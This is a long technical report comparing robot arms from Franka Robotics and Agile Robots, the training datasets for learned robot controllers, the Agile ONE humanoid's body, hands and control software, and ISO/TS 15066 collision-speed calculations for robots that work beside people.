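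Sharing one design helped because a recorded movement meant the same thing on every copy. To test whether the data was useful, Khazatsky and colleagues trained controllers for six tasks, such as putting an apple in a pot and closing the lid. Each controller learned from 50 to 150 recordings of its own task, and in one version half of every training batch came from DROID. That version's success rate was 22 percentage points higher than the next best method's under familiar conditions, and 17 points higher when the team added distracting objects or swapped the object. The gain is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size is uncertain because the team made only ten attempts per task in each condition.

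The variety of the recordings also seems to have mattered. The team compared two subsets of 7,362 recordings each, one from 20 settings and the other drawn from the whole dataset. Controllers trained on the more varied subset coped better with changed conditions.

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) took the opposite approach, pooling 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories and covering 22 kinds of robot. The Franka arm appears in more of the datasets than any other robot, and in the most distinct settings. However, the xArm, a rival arm, and Google's own research robot contributed the most individual recordings, because of a few very large datasets.

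The mixture of robots also made the data harder to combine. O'Neill and colleagues reduced every robot's commands to seven numbers: three for the tool's position, three for its angle and one for the gripper. They did not align the robots' coordinate systems, and the numbers are positions for some robots and speeds for others. The same seven numbers can therefore produce very different movements on two robots. DROID avoids this problem by using one arm throughout.

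These datasets then became a reason to buy more of the same arm. *RoboArena* (2025), a scheme for testing robot models at several universities at once, uses the DROID setup mainly because the training data already existed. The paper also notes that several universities already had the setup, which a distributed test needs. A laboratory that buys a different arm today may get a better machine, but it has to collect more of its own data and can't join such a comparison without extra work.

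The FR3 mostly shares this advantage, since it has the same payload, reach and number of joints as the Panda. But its sixth joint turns from 25 to 265 degrees, while the Panda's turns from −1 to 215. Assuming both data sheets measure from the same zero, an FR3 cannot copy a recorded Panda movement joint for joint if the sixth joint went below 25 degrees. It would have to reach the same tool position in another posture, which the seventh joint often makes possible.

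### The Thor series

Thor arms are for factory jobs whose requirements an engineer can specify in advance. Agile Robots recommends the Thor 3 for light assembly in tight spaces, the Thor 12 for heavier assembly and for loading machines, and the Thor 20 for jobs such as stacking goods on pallets. All five Thor arms use the same programming software, so a technician who has learned one can set up another.

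*Powerful versatility*, Agile Robots' product page for the Thor series, limits the Thor 3 to the Asia-Pacific region and marks the Thor 20 as "coming soon". The page is undated, so the Thor 20 may have gone on sale since. It lists no restriction for the Thor 7, Thor 7 Pro and Thor 12, which leaves European customers with those three. Franka Robotics lists FR3 sales contacts for the United States, Canada, Europe, Asia and the Middle East.

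Most Thor arms seem to lack joint torque sensors. The March 2026 brochure mentions them only for the Thor 7 Pro, which it presents as an upgrade of the Thor 7 for customers who need more dexterity. The product page likewise gives a force accuracy only for the Pro. A Thor 12 would therefore probably disappoint a buyer who wanted it to fit plugs by touch. Several accounts of the company nevertheless attribute the sensors to its whole range. Sacra writes that torque sensors are "embedded in every joint" across Agile Robots' hardware, and Robotics and Automation News, in a report on a trade fair in June 2026, relays a similar general statement from the company.

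The confusion may come partly from collision detection, which Agile Robots advertises for every Thor. An arm without torque sensors can still detect a hard knock from a sudden jump in motor current, and stop. Friction in the gears makes this method far too coarse to detect whether a connector has clicked into place.

At the trade fair in Nagoya, a Thor 7 Pro assembled engine cylinder heads and monitored the force to check that each component had gone in correctly. This is a sensible use of the sensors because a crooked part may look fine to a camera but pushes back too early or too hard. The demonstration doesn't show how often the check misses a bad part.

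The brochure lists an electrical connection for tools at the end of the Thor 7, 12 and 20, but none for the 7 Pro, so an electric gripper on the Pro would need a separate cable along the arm. This is a small inconvenience on most robots, but a force-sensing robot can register the cable's pull as contact.

### Measuring half a newton on the Thor 7 Pro

Agile Robots says the Thor 7 Pro detects force with a "relative accuracy of 0.5 N", which is roughly the weight of an egg. Suppose the arm reaches out horizontally to its full 0.9 m with a 7 kg load, and the load touches something that pushes it up with 0.5 N. The joint that carries this is the shoulder, the second joint from the base:

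contact: 0.5 N × 0.9 m = 0.45 N·m

load: 7 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 62 N·m

So the contact changes the torque from the load by about one part in 137. The arm's own weight makes the contact harder to detect. Agile Robots does not publish how the arm's 38 kg are distributed, but if half were beyond the shoulder, centred 0.4 m out, it would add about 75 N·m. The sensor would then have to detect a change of one part in 300.

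Resolution, the smallest step a sensor can register, is the easier requirement. Duke University's *Robot hand*, a web page about a Panda, lists torque sensors with 13-bit resolution, which divide their range into 8,192 steps. If such a sensor covered 200 N·m in each direction, each step would be about 0.05 N·m, and the contact would register as nine steps. The competitor Kassow Robots advertises steps as small as 0.024 N·m, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Kassow Robots Introduces Sensitive Arm Technology for Enhanced Collaborative Robotics* (2025).

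KUKA's *Product Portfolio* gives an accuracy of ±2% for the torque measurement in each joint of the LBR iiwa, a well-known force-sensing arm. If that means 2% of the reading, the error at 62 N·m would be about 1.2 N·m, equivalent to 1.4 N at the tool, which is nearly three times the figure Agile Robots gives.

The word "relative" probably explains the difference. A controller can take a reading just before contact and subtract it from later readings, which cancels any constant error. The sensor then only needs to measure the change correctly. Franka Emika's 2019 data sheet for the Panda also gave a relative force accuracy, of 0.8 N. The Thor 7 Pro's figure is much smaller in proportion to payload, though. Its 0.5 N is 0.7% of the weight of its 7 kg payload, while the Panda's 0.8 N is 2.7% of the weight of its 3 kg payload. Better sensors could explain this, but so could a test with a light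 load in a favourable posture, and the brochure does not describe the test.

Subtracting an earlier reading also works only if nothing else changes. Accelerating a 7 kg load at 0.07 m/s² takes 0.5 N, and reaching the arm's top speed of 2.5 m/s in half a second requires about 70 times that acceleration. The arm must therefore either slow to a low, nearly constant speed before contact or predict inertial forces very precisely. A 50 g error in the weight of a newly grasped part has the same effect as a 0.5 N touch.

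A sideways push is much easier to detect. The base joint of an upright arm turns about a vertical axis, so the arm's weight produces no torque around it. A push of 0.5 N at full reach produces 0.45 N·m at that joint, where the background torque is close to zero when the arm is still.

### Diana 7 and Yu 5

The Diana 7 is closer to the FR3 than any Thor arm. Agile Robots' *Diana 7* (2026) lists seven joints with a torque sensor in each, a payload of 7 kg, a reach of 923 mm, a repeatability of ±0.05 mm and a weight of 28 kg. Researchers have been able to control it through the Franka Control Interface since February 2025, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Now compatible with FCI* (2025), so a laboratory that outgrows the FR3's 3 kg payload can keep much of its software. The Yu 5 Industrial is a six-joint collaborative robot, an arm designed to share a workspace with people without a full safety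 fence. It has a built-in camera and a torque sensor in every joint. Agile Robots' *Yu 5 Industrial* gives a weight of 31.5 kg and a payload of 5 kg at a distance of 1,000 mm or 7 kg at 850 mm. Four of the eight arms have joint torque sensors: the FR3, the Diana 7, the Yu 5 and the Thor 7 Pro.

### What a learned controller can do with torque sensing

A learned controller, such as a vision-language-action model, is trained on examples of its task. On a position-controlled arm without a force sensor, it can set where the arm should go but not how hard it pushes. It can detect a problem only through the cameras or from the arm stopping short of its target. When a gripper pushes a plug into a socket, it often blocks the cameras' view of where the two meet.

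Torque sensors can provide the missing input. A plug resting on the rim of its socket may look almost the same as one that has started to slide in, but it pushes back more. How soon the arm can detect this force depends on its stiffness setting. At 500 N/m, the target position has to move 1 mm past the point of contact before the force reaches 0.5 N, but at the FR3's stiffest setting about 0.17 mm is enough. The model could then back the plug off and try a slightly different position, or use the force to detect that the plug is fully in.

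On an arm that accepts torque commands, the model can also set the stiffness along with the target, for example keeping the arm stiff while it carries a part and softening it just before insertion. The model could even command the joint torques directly if it ran fast enough. The FR3 and the Diana 7 allow this kind of control. For the Thor 7 Pro, Agile Robots mentions "multiple drive modes" and an open programming interface, but the brochure doesn't specify whether outside software can command torques or how often it can send commands. Anyone planning to run a learned controller on that arm should ask about this first.

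Joint torque sensors also let a person teach the arm a task by guiding it by hand. But the sensors measure the person's push together with the contact force at the tool, and the two are hard to separate. A laboratory that wants clean recordings of the contact force needs either teleoperation or an extra sensor at the wrist.

The large datasets have so far left much of this potential unused. DROID's published list of recorded data includes camera images, joint positions and speeds, the tool's position and speed, and the state of the gripper, all recorded 15 times a second. It does not include torques, although every Panda in the project measured them. The shared format that O'Neill and colleagues used for Open X-Embodiment has images and instructions as input and tool movements as output, with no place for force. A model trained only on such data cannot have learned to connect a force with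 its consequences, even if it runs on a better arm.

The arm can still help such a model indirectly if a faster controller beneath the model uses the torque interface to follow its position targets softly. This is probably the main practical benefit of torque control today for most learned controllers on Franka arms. It is also a good reason to collect more datasets that include force, like FMB.

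Some arms instead have a single force and torque sensor built into the wrist. On the UR5e, a popular six-joint arm from Universal Robots, it measures up to 50 N in each direction, according to the company's *UR5e fact sheet*. Such a sensor doesn't carry the arm's own weight, so it avoids much of the difficulty in the Thor 7 Pro calculation. For plugging in connectors, it may work as well as sensors in every joint.

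### What the data sheets leave out

Agile Robots lists a force accuracy of 0.5 N for the Thor 7 Pro, the Diana 7 and the Yu 5. The three arms differ in weight, joints and reach, so they are unlikely to perform exactly alike, and the figure is probably a rounded specification that all three are supposed to meet. The Thor 7 Pro brochure refers to detecting force, while *Integrated vision*, the Yu 5's product page, refers to controlling it. These are different abilities, since an arm may measure a force correctly and still respond too slowly to hold it steady.

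The Panda's 2019 data sheet was more informative than the FR3's. It listed force resolution (below 0.05 N) separately from relative accuracy (0.8 N), and gave the sensor's noise and the region in which the figures applied. The FR3's data sheet omits most of these numbers, although the FR3 is the newer arm and Franka Robotics sells it to researchers who care about them.

Independent measurements can fill some of the gap. In *On the Interaction Force Sensing Accuracy Of Franka Emika Panda Robot*, Budau Petrea, Bertoni and Oboe (2021) compared the Panda's force estimate with readings from a load cell, a separate force gauge. They found that friction and other disturbances heavily affected the joint torque measurements, even with sensors in every joint. After correcting for this with data collected without contact, they judged the estimate "fairly good". This suggests that researchers can get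 useful force estimates if they do their own calibration, but may not get accurate ones without it. A similar test of the Thor 7 Pro would be more useful to a buyer than more precise figures in the brochure.

Position figures also need careful reading. The Panda returned to a taught point within 0.1 mm, but its data sheet listed deviations of up to 1.25 mm from the intended path on the way. The first figure matters for picking up a part, and the second for laying a bead of glue. The FR3's brochure calls path deviation "negligible" without giving a number, and the Thor brochure doesn't mention it.

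Agile Robots states in the small print of its Thor and Diana 7 brochures that the contents are not a binding representation of the product's characteristics. The published figures also have minor inconsistencies. For example, the Thor product page gives the range's top speed as 3 m/s in one paragraph but lists 3.7 m/s for the Thor 12 further down. A buyer would therefore want the important values written into the purchase contract.

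Durability is harder to judge because neither the FR3's current data sheet nor the Thor brochure gives an expected life. Franka Emika gave the Panda an expected life of 20,000 hours at about two thirds of its rated load, which is ten years of single eight-hour shifts at 250 working days a year, but only about two years and three months of running day and night. A factory that wants to run an FR3 or Thor arm around the clock would have to get an expected life from the maker or another customer.

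## The Agile ONE humanoid: body, hands and control

The FR3 and Thor arms are bolted in place, while the Agile ONE has two arms and walks around a factory on legs. Agile Robots (2025) presented it on 19 November 2025 as the company's first humanoid, with two five-fingered hands and its own AI model developed by the company.

### The body

Agile Robots left the dimensions out of its launch release, so the basic figures come from press reports. heise online's *Munich robotics company Agile Robots showcases its first humanoid robot* gave the height, weight, payload and speed at launch, and noted that the company had not disclosed the battery life or the type of motors. Two months later, Electronics360's *Human-like robot promises to reshape the factory floor* (2026) added the battery life and the number of degrees of freedom. Humanoid.Guide's *Agile One*, an unverified and undated directory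 entry, gives different figures for both. Agile Robots' product page, *The next evolution in Physical AI*, still gave the same walking speed in September 2026.

| Feature | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 174 cm | November 2025 | heise online |
| Weight | 69 kg | November 2025 | heise online |
| Payload | 20 kg | November 2025 | heise online |
| Walking speed | 2 m/s | November 2025 and September 2026 | heise online, Agile Robots |
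| Battery life | up to 8 hours | January 2026 | Electronics360 |
| Battery life | 3 hours | undated | Humanoid.Guide |
| Degrees of freedom | 71 | January 2026 | Electronics360 |
| Degrees of freedom | 40 | undated | Humanoid.Guide |
| Joints in each hand | 21 | September 2026 | Agile Robots |

An eight-hour runtime would cover a whole shift and exceed that of some heavier rivals. Boston Dynamics (2026) lists a runtime of four hours for its 90 kg Atlas, or two with heavy lifting. Agility's 129 kg Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and recharges in nine minutes, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026).

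Running for eight hours is hard because it takes a heavy battery. If the Agile ONE drew 400 watts on average, including its computer, it would use 3.2 kilowatt-hours over eight hours. A good lithium battery stores about 200 watt-hours per kilogram, so the battery would weigh roughly 16 kg, nearly a quarter of the robot's weight. Three hours would take only 6 kg. Eight hours is possible if the robot spends much of the shift standing still. Vincent Weckert, the company's head of design, said in the German Design Council's *Our Design Bridges the Gap Between the Present and the Future* that the robot needs a battery of a certain size to run for a useful time, and that the torso has to be big enough to hold it.

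The Agile ONE's 20 kg payload is 29% of its weight. Atlas can carry a third of its weight for sustained periods, and Digit 5 about 18%. Boston Dynamics also gives limits for Atlas for a brief lift (50 kg) and for one hand (20 kg). The Agile ONE has only a single payload figure, so it is unclear whether it applies to one hand or two, and for how long.

The robot senses its surroundings with cameras, microphones, proximity sensors and LiDARs (laser scanners that measure distance). At launch, it also had a rear-facing camera. A chest display and ring-shaped lights for eyes show people what it is doing. Weckert describes a display on the shoulder instead of on the chest, and a light strip on the back of the head that shows people approaching from behind whether the robot has detected them.

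Besides the Agile ONE, Agile Robots makes humanoids on wheels, according to Rory Sexton, its senior vice president of operations, quoted in *Agile Robots launches Agile ONE industrial humanoid* (Demaitre, 2025). Ciupek (2026), in *GTC in Berlin*, noted in October that the robots leaving the company's humanoid assembly can differ in configuration. The walking speed in the table applies to a humanoid with legs, and the weight probably does too.

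### The hand

In her interview with Lüber, Schön-Behanzin called the hand "by far the most complex component" of a humanoid. The Agile ONE's hand has five modular fingers and 21 joints, as does the Agile Hand, which the company sells separately. Agile Robots' 2025 data sheet for that product, *Agile Hand*, is therefore the best guide to what the humanoid's hand can do.

Each finger has four joints but only three independent movements, because one joint is coupled to another and bends with it. The end joint of a human finger behaves in much the same way. An additional motor swings the thumb across the palm to face the fingers. The totals are:

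joints: 5 × 4 + 1 = 21

degrees of freedom: 5 × 3 + 1 = 16

Sixteen of the hand's 21 joints move independently. In the earlier edition of Agile Robots' *Agile Hand* brochure, the thumb motor was optional, and the basic hand had 20 joints and 15 degrees of freedom. Agile Robots' current product page, *Human like dexterity*, still gives "15 or 16" degrees of freedom, so a buyer should check that the thumb motor is included. DirectIndustry's *With Agile One, Germany’s Agile Robots Wants to Be a Force* (2026) lists 21 degrees of freedom, which is probably a count of the joints.

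The same confusion may have inflated the figure for the whole robot. If the 71 degrees of freedom include 21 joints in each hand, 29 are left for the body, which could plausibly be seven per arm, six per leg and three for the waist and neck. Counting only independent movements in the hands would then bring the total down to 61. The directory's figure of 40 is harder to explain. Leaving out the hands can't alone account for it, because two identical hands would have an even number of degrees of freedom and the difference from 71 is 31.

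Each of the 16 driven joints in the Agile Hand has a torque sensor and a position sensor. In the launch release, Agile Robots promised "force-torque sensors in every joint". A force-torque sensor usually measures force in three directions and torque about three axes, but the data sheet suggests that each driven joint has only one torque measurement. Touch sensors are optional on the hand sold separately, but the launch release lists fingertip sensors as part of the Agile ONE.

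Touch sensors help because torque alone isn't enough to locate where an object is pressing on a finger. A force of 5 N on a fingertip 8 cm from the knuckle produces a torque of 0.4 N·m at the knuckle, and so does a force of 10 N halfway along the finger. Comparing the torques at the knuckle and the next joint narrows down the location, but a touch sensor measures it directly.

The hand weighs 1.5 kg, so it would use up half the payload of an FR3. Its joints turn at up to 360 degrees a second, fast enough to bend a finger through a right angle in a quarter of a second. Each fingertip can press with 10 N, which is modest. If the thumb and a finger pinch a part with 10 N from each side, and friction can resist half the pressing force, they can hold:

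2 × 0.5 × 10 N = 10 N, or about 1 kg

The Agile ONE therefore can't carry a 20 kg load by pinching it. It would have to hook its fingers through a crate's handles or support the crate from below with its palms or forearms.

Chen told Demaitre that the hand is based on his doctoral work 12 years earlier. The DLR Hand II, an older research hand from the same agency, had four identical fingers with three degrees of freedom each and one more in the palm. DLR lists three torque sensors in every finger. The Agile Hand keeps the interchangeable fingers, torque sensing and joint speed. It has one more finger and weighs 0.3 kg less, but the older hand could press three times as hard, with a force of 30 N.

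### Is it the most dexterous?

In the launch release, Agile Robots called the Agile ONE's hand "the world's most dexterous robotic hand", but did not describe a test or name a rival. Engineers have no single agreed measure of dexterity. They may count independent movements, check how many points on the other fingers the thumb can reach, or time a set of tasks.

| Hand | Fingers | Degrees of freedom | Fingertip force | Weight |
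|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLR Hand II | 4 | 13 | 30 N | 1.8 kg |
| Agile Hand | 5 | 16 | 10 N | 1.5 kg |
| DexHand 021 | 5 | 12 driven, 7 passive | over 10 N | 1 kg |
| WUJI Hand 2 | 5 | 20 | unknown | unknown |

The DexHand figures come from *Development of the Bioinspired Tendon-Driven DexHand 021 with Proprioceptive Compliance Control* (2025), which also reports that the hand estimated force to within 0.2 N. The Agile Hand's data sheet has no comparable figure. The Agile Hand has more driven joints than the DexHand, but the WUJI Hand 2, from a company in Shenzhen, has four more degrees of freedom, according to EconoTimes' *Agile Robots’ Agile ONE SN Pairs Nvidia Tech With Two Wuji Hands* (2026). Agile Robots chose the WUJI hand for the Agile ONE SN, a smaller research humanoid announced with Nvidia in October 2026. Price, size or Nvidia's preferences may explain the choice, and the WUJI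 hand may not have existed in its present form when Agile Robots made its claim. But if dexterity means the number of independent movements, the claim is no longer true.

Demonstrations are better evidence of what the hands can do than joint counts. The launch videos showed the hand grasping small objects such as screws, and heise online left open whether it could do more delicate assembly. In April 2026, two Agile ONEs assembled and packed miniature Diana 7 arms at a trade fair in Hanover, according to Hannover Messe's *Agile ONE Brings Physical AI to Industry* (2026). So the hands can do at least a prepared assembly job. Without the number of attempts and failures, nobody can rank them against another hand doing the same job.

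Agile Robots used the vaguer term "world-leading" in *Humanoid Agile ONE embodies Physical AI at Hannover Messe 2026* (2026). Independent comparison may become easier. Scharf (2026) reported in *Entscheidungshilfe für die Industrie* that Fraunhofer IPA, a German manufacturing research institute, had built a benchmark to supply the comparable figures that had been missing for humanoids. The institute demonstrated it on the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid.

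### Three layers of control

Chen described the control software to Demaitre as having three layers. "Slow thinking" plans a task step by step. "Fast thinking" carries out individual actions, such as grasping an object or opening a gate, and deals with sudden changes. Beneath them, a high-frequency layer controls fine manipulation. Chen compared this to the way people hold something without thinking about how to position each finger.

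Control is split this way because gripping requires faster reactions than planning. A part that slips out of the fingers falls about 1.2 cm in the first 50 milliseconds, so a planner that needs a second to respond would react far too late. The Agile Hand accepts 1,000 commands a second, so a simple controller can start tightening the grip within a few milliseconds, although the motors take longer to build up force. The planner can take a second to work out which part to fetch next.

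Agile Robots has not published how often the upper two layers run or what they pass to each other. In similar systems, the planner usually sends a short instruction to a vision-language-action model, which turns it into target positions. The bottom layer could be another learned model or the kind of compliant control the Agile Hand already uses, which works from joint torque and position. The difference matters to a factory because engineers can analyse a conventional controller's force limits much more easily than a neural network's.

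The robot runs its AI models on its own computer, so it doesn't have to wait for a response from a data centre. Chen said Nvidia provides the computing power and Agile Robots trains the models itself. It trains them in the Industrial AI Cloud, a German facility run by Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia with about 10,000 Nvidia processors, according to heise online. A separate platform called AgileCore connects the humanoid to the company's arms and vehicles.

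### What trained the model

Agile Robots combines factory recordings, simulations and data from people. Henner Brandes, its head of communications, told DirectIndustry that the factory data comes from the company's own sites and from customers who agree to share it. The company records people's hand and body movements, along with teleoperation, at what its product page calls "data farms". Ciupek reported that Franka arms in Munich also gather data for the models.

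The launch release describes the factory data as "one of Europe's largest real-world industrial datasets" but doesn't give its size in hours or recordings. Variety may matter more than size, since the DROID experiments suggest that varied data is more useful, and an arm that fits the same part 5,000 times a day produces 5,000 nearly identical recordings. Most of the factory data also presumably comes from arms with simple grippers, so a humanoid can learn little from it about using five fingers. Some of the company's arms do measure joint torque, and if the company kept those readings, the model could learn from contact forces, which DROID left out. The company has not said whether it kept them.

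Chen calls the mixture a "data pyramid", with teleoperation and field data at the base, simulation in the middle, and videos and images at the top. Other developers often put videos at the base and robot data at the top, because videos are plentiful and robot recordings are scarce. If the width of each layer represents quantity, Agile Robots would have more robot data than video, which would be remarkable, but Chen may have meant only that robot data is the foundation.

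After visiting the company in September, Christa (2026) concluded in *Wo hierzulande Roboter Roboter bauen* that training data was a bigger bottleneck than the AI models. Sven Parusel, the company's head of research partnerships, had said in a panel discussion in February that there is probably never enough data, but that it also has to be good.

Brandes said that the robot doesn't have to be trained in a specific environment, while heise online reported that it adapts to new tasks through further training for the application. Both can be right, since a robot that has learned to load one kind of machine may work in a different hall but still need fine-tuning to load a different machine.

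### From carrying boxes to plugging in a cable

The launch release lists five kinds of work: gathering and transporting material, pick-and-place, machine tending, tool use and fine manipulation. Carrying boxes depends on payload and battery life and requires little finger dexterity. Machine tending means loading and unloading a machine, and a slow robot leaves expensive equipment idle. To use a power drill, the hand must grip the handle firmly while one finger moves the trigger. Fine manipulation, such as starting a screw, depends most on the force sensors.

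*Agile ONE humanoid robot for industrial applications* (Bergmeier, April 2026) lists transport, machine feeding, packing, sorting and other logistics as typical uses. These are mostly the coarser jobs, and the robot will probably earn money from them first. Handling cables is harder because they bend. Ciupek reported that the company is taking cable threading from a robotics competition into practical use.

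The following sequence shows how the three layers could work together to plug in a cable. It is not a published Agile Robots procedure, and the forces and distances are only examples.

1. A worker asks the robot to connect a cable to a control box. The planning layer combines the spoken request with the camera images and divides the job into steps: find the cable, grip the plug, bring it to the socket, push it in and check it.
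2. The action layer uses the cameras to guide the hand to the cable. It aims for the stiff plug, since the cable behind it would bend.
3. The fingers close. When the joint torque sensors register a grip of 3 N, the fine-control layer holds the force there. The fingertip sensors show whether the plug is sitting straight.
4. The action layer brings the plug to the socket. By now the hand is blocking the cameras' view of the opening.
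5. The plug catches on the rim, 2 mm short of its target position. With the arm behaving like a spring of 500 N/m, the contact force is only 1 N. The action layer shifts the plug sideways in small steps until the resistance drops and the tip slides in.
6. The fine-control layer increases the grip and the push until the latch clicks, which appears in the torque readings as a sudden drop. The planning layer then calls for a gentle tug to check the connection. If the plug comes out, the robot tries again or asks for help.

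This hand could lose its grip during the last push to insert a plug. Forces peaked at around 20 N in the connector test with GPT-6 Astra, but by the friction estimate above, a plug pinched between thumb and finger with 10 N of grip force would slip at a push of about 10 N. The robot would have to brace the back of the plug against its palm or several fingers.

It is also unclear whether the arms have force-torque sensors, since the launch release mentions them only in the hands. If the arms have none, the finger sensors have to detect the contact through the grip, which is harder when the plug shifts between the fingers.

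### Legs, wheels or a fixed arm

Weckert argues for the human shape because people built factories around the human body. A robot of similar size can use the same aisles, shelves and tools, so the owner doesn't have to rebuild the workplace. A human-shaped robot can also copy recorded human movements more directly than a machine with a different layout. Agile Robots has a commercial motive for building humanoids as well. Chen cited market research that puts the potential market for humanoids at $1.2 trillion to $4 trillion by 2035, compared with around $300 billion for industrial automation.

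Most of this supports human-like arms, hands and height but has little bearing on legs, since a torso on a wheeled base can reach the same shelf and hold the same drill. Legs are useful on stairs, over kerbs and in places too cluttered for wheels, but factory floors are mostly flat. Bergmeier argues that a mobile base is simpler, more efficient and safer to operate there.

Balance is part of the reason. If the Agile ONE holds a 15 kg box 40 cm in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 7 cm, and the robot has to lean back to compensate. DLR's *Agile Justin* describes a research humanoid with a 45 kg upper body on a 150 kg wheeled platform. The same box, held at the same distance, would move the combined centre of mass by only about 3 cm. The disadvantage is that Agile Justin weighs nearly three times as much as the Agile ONE.

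Legs also make precise work harder. If a standing robot sways by half a degree at the ankles, a hand 1.2 m above the floor moves by about 1 cm. The cameras and the arm can correct some of that, but a Thor 12 bolted to a bench doesn't sway and returns to the same point within 0.05 mm. For a job that stays in one place, such as the two-armed gearbox assembly that Parusel described to DirectIndustry, a pair of fixed arms is the obvious choice.

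Agile Robots doesn't seem to disagree. Brandes said that mobile robots or arms may be better in some cases and that humanoids won't replace all existing machines. Ciupek's October report from the company describes legs as a side issue in practice for now, and treats the choice of legs and hands as dependent on the application. Christa wrote that the somersaults and dancing were more than a show. A robot that can land a somersault should at least recover better from a stumble, which will matter more if humanoids move into places with stairs and uneven ground.

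For most factories today, the wheeled version looks like the better buy, unless the legged one turns out to be much cheaper. Agile Robots has no fixed price for the Agile ONE, because it sells the robot as part of a larger automation project.

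## What it takes to work safely beside people

On its product page for the Thor series, Agile Robots writes that the arms can operate safely alongside people through features such as collision detection. These features can't ensure safety on their own, because the danger depends on the job as much as on the arm. An expert quoted in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* gave the example of a deliberately weak robot that would still need guarding because it handles a knife.

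### Stopping, keeping distance and limiting force

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its integration into a workplace. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, added detailed rules for robots that share a space with people. According to *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*, from the legal-risk website Humanoid Liability, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has absorbed those rules and uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of "cobots". Most of the research literature still cites ISO/TS 15066.

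*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's four modes of working together. In one, hand guiding, a person steers the arm directly. The other three protect people doing something else nearby.

The simplest way to protect people working near a robot is a monitored stop. The robot halts when somebody enters its area, and a safety circuit checks that it stays still until they leave. This works well if a worker loads parts every ten minutes, but the robot would stop too often if the worker reached in every ten seconds.

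Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot keep moving as long as it could stop before contact. Suppose a person walks towards a Thor 7 Pro at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at its top speed of 2.5 m/s, and the arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake. The person covers 0.8 m in that time and the arm about 0.75 m, so the arm has to start reacting when they are still 1.55 m apart, plus a margin for sensor errors. That distance is well beyond the arm's reach of 0.9 m. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) arrived at a distance of 0.73 m for a lighter arm that only had to slow down.

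Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below the level at which injuries are likely. It is the mode that makes work without a fence possible, according to a guide from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. However, the robot usually has to move slowly even when nobody is near. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes proposals to switch between the two modes, so that the arm runs fast while people are far away and limits its force once they come close.

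### How fast may the arm hit somebody?

ISO/TS 15066 contains a formula for the highest speed at which a robot may bump into a person:

v = F / √(μk)

- v is the speed of the robot relative to the body part, in m/s.
- F is the largest force the specification permits on that body part, in newtons.
- k is the stiffness of the body part, in N/m.
- μ is the reduced mass of the robot and the body part together, in kilograms: μ = 1 / (1/m_R + 1/m_H).
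- m_H is the effective mass of the body part.
- m_R is the effective mass of the robot, which is half the mass of its moving parts plus the load it carries.

The formula comes from an energy balance. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that the specification treats the body part as a linear spring that absorbs all the energy of the collision. A spring that pushes back with force F has stored energy F²/(2k), and the collision supplies ½μv². Setting the two equal and solving for v gives the formula.

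If all 38 kg of a Thor 7 Pro count as moving mass and it carries its full 7 kg, its effective mass is 38/2 + 7 = 26 kg. For a hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives a permitted force of 280 N during the first half second and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. The usual value for the hand's effective mass is 0.6 kg:

μ = 1 / (1/26 + 1/0.6) ≈ 0.59 kg

v = 280 / √(0.59 × 75,000) ≈ 1.3 m/s

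The chest is softer, at 25,000 N/m, but it has an effective mass of 40 kg and can't move out of the way as easily. With the same 280 N:

μ = 1 / (1/26 + 1/40) ≈ 15.8 kg

v = 280 / √(15.8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.45 m/s

The specification also limits pressure, which matters for small or hard-edged tools. *Safe physical HRI* assumes contact over one square centimetre of the chest. For that area, the pressure limit allows only 240 N, so the Thor 7 Pro would have to stay below about 0.38 m/s.

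Both chest speeds are less than a fifth of the arm's top speed of 2.5 m/s. At top speed, the formula predicts a force of about 520 N on a hand and 1,570 N on a chest. A 90 cm movement takes two seconds at 0.45 m/s, compared with about 0.4 seconds at top speed, ignoring acceleration.

A hand caught between the arm and a table can't recoil, so the reduced mass becomes the robot's full effective mass. The limit for the Thor 7 Pro then falls to 0.2 m/s, and if the arm is still pressing after half a second, the permitted force drops to 140 N. The same calculation for a lighter and a heavier arm, each with a full load, gives:

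| Arm | Effective mass | Free hand | Chest | Trapped hand | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Research 3 | 12.2 kg | 1.35 m/s | 0.58 m/s | 0.29 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| Thor 7 Pro | 26 kg | 1.34 m/s | 0.45 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| Thor 20 | 56 kg | 1.33 m/s | 0.37 m/s | 0.14 m/s | 2.8 m/s |

The weight of the arm matters a good deal when it hits a chest or a trapped hand, but hardly at all when it hits a free hand, which is so light that almost any robot knocks it aside. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, the final draft of the current ISO 10218-2 also has a reduced-speed mode, in which any contact below 0.25 m/s counts as safe. By the formula, a loaded Thor 7 Pro at that speed would press a trapped hand with about 350 N, so it would be safer to run the arm more slowly wherever a hand could get caught.

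These speeds are approximate. The 38 kg figure overstates the moving mass because the arm's base doesn't move, but using 30 kg raises the chest limit only to 0.47 m/s. More importantly, an arm's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of impact. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how to interpret the specification, calls the half-the-mass rule simplified and inaccurate. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a critical review, warns that assumptions in the specification may affect the safety assessment and the robot's performance.

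The values for the human body are also still changing. The research institute Fraunhofer IFF tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressure gauge between 2015 and 2019. According to DGUV's *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, the tests produced limits for all 29 body parts in the specification and required new stiffness values. If a body part were half as stiff as the table assumes, the permitted speed would rise by about 40%.

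The specification doesn't allow a moving robot to hit a person's head at any speed. Anyone who leans over a bench to look at a part can bring their head within reach of a Thor 7 Pro, so force limiting alone won't protect them.

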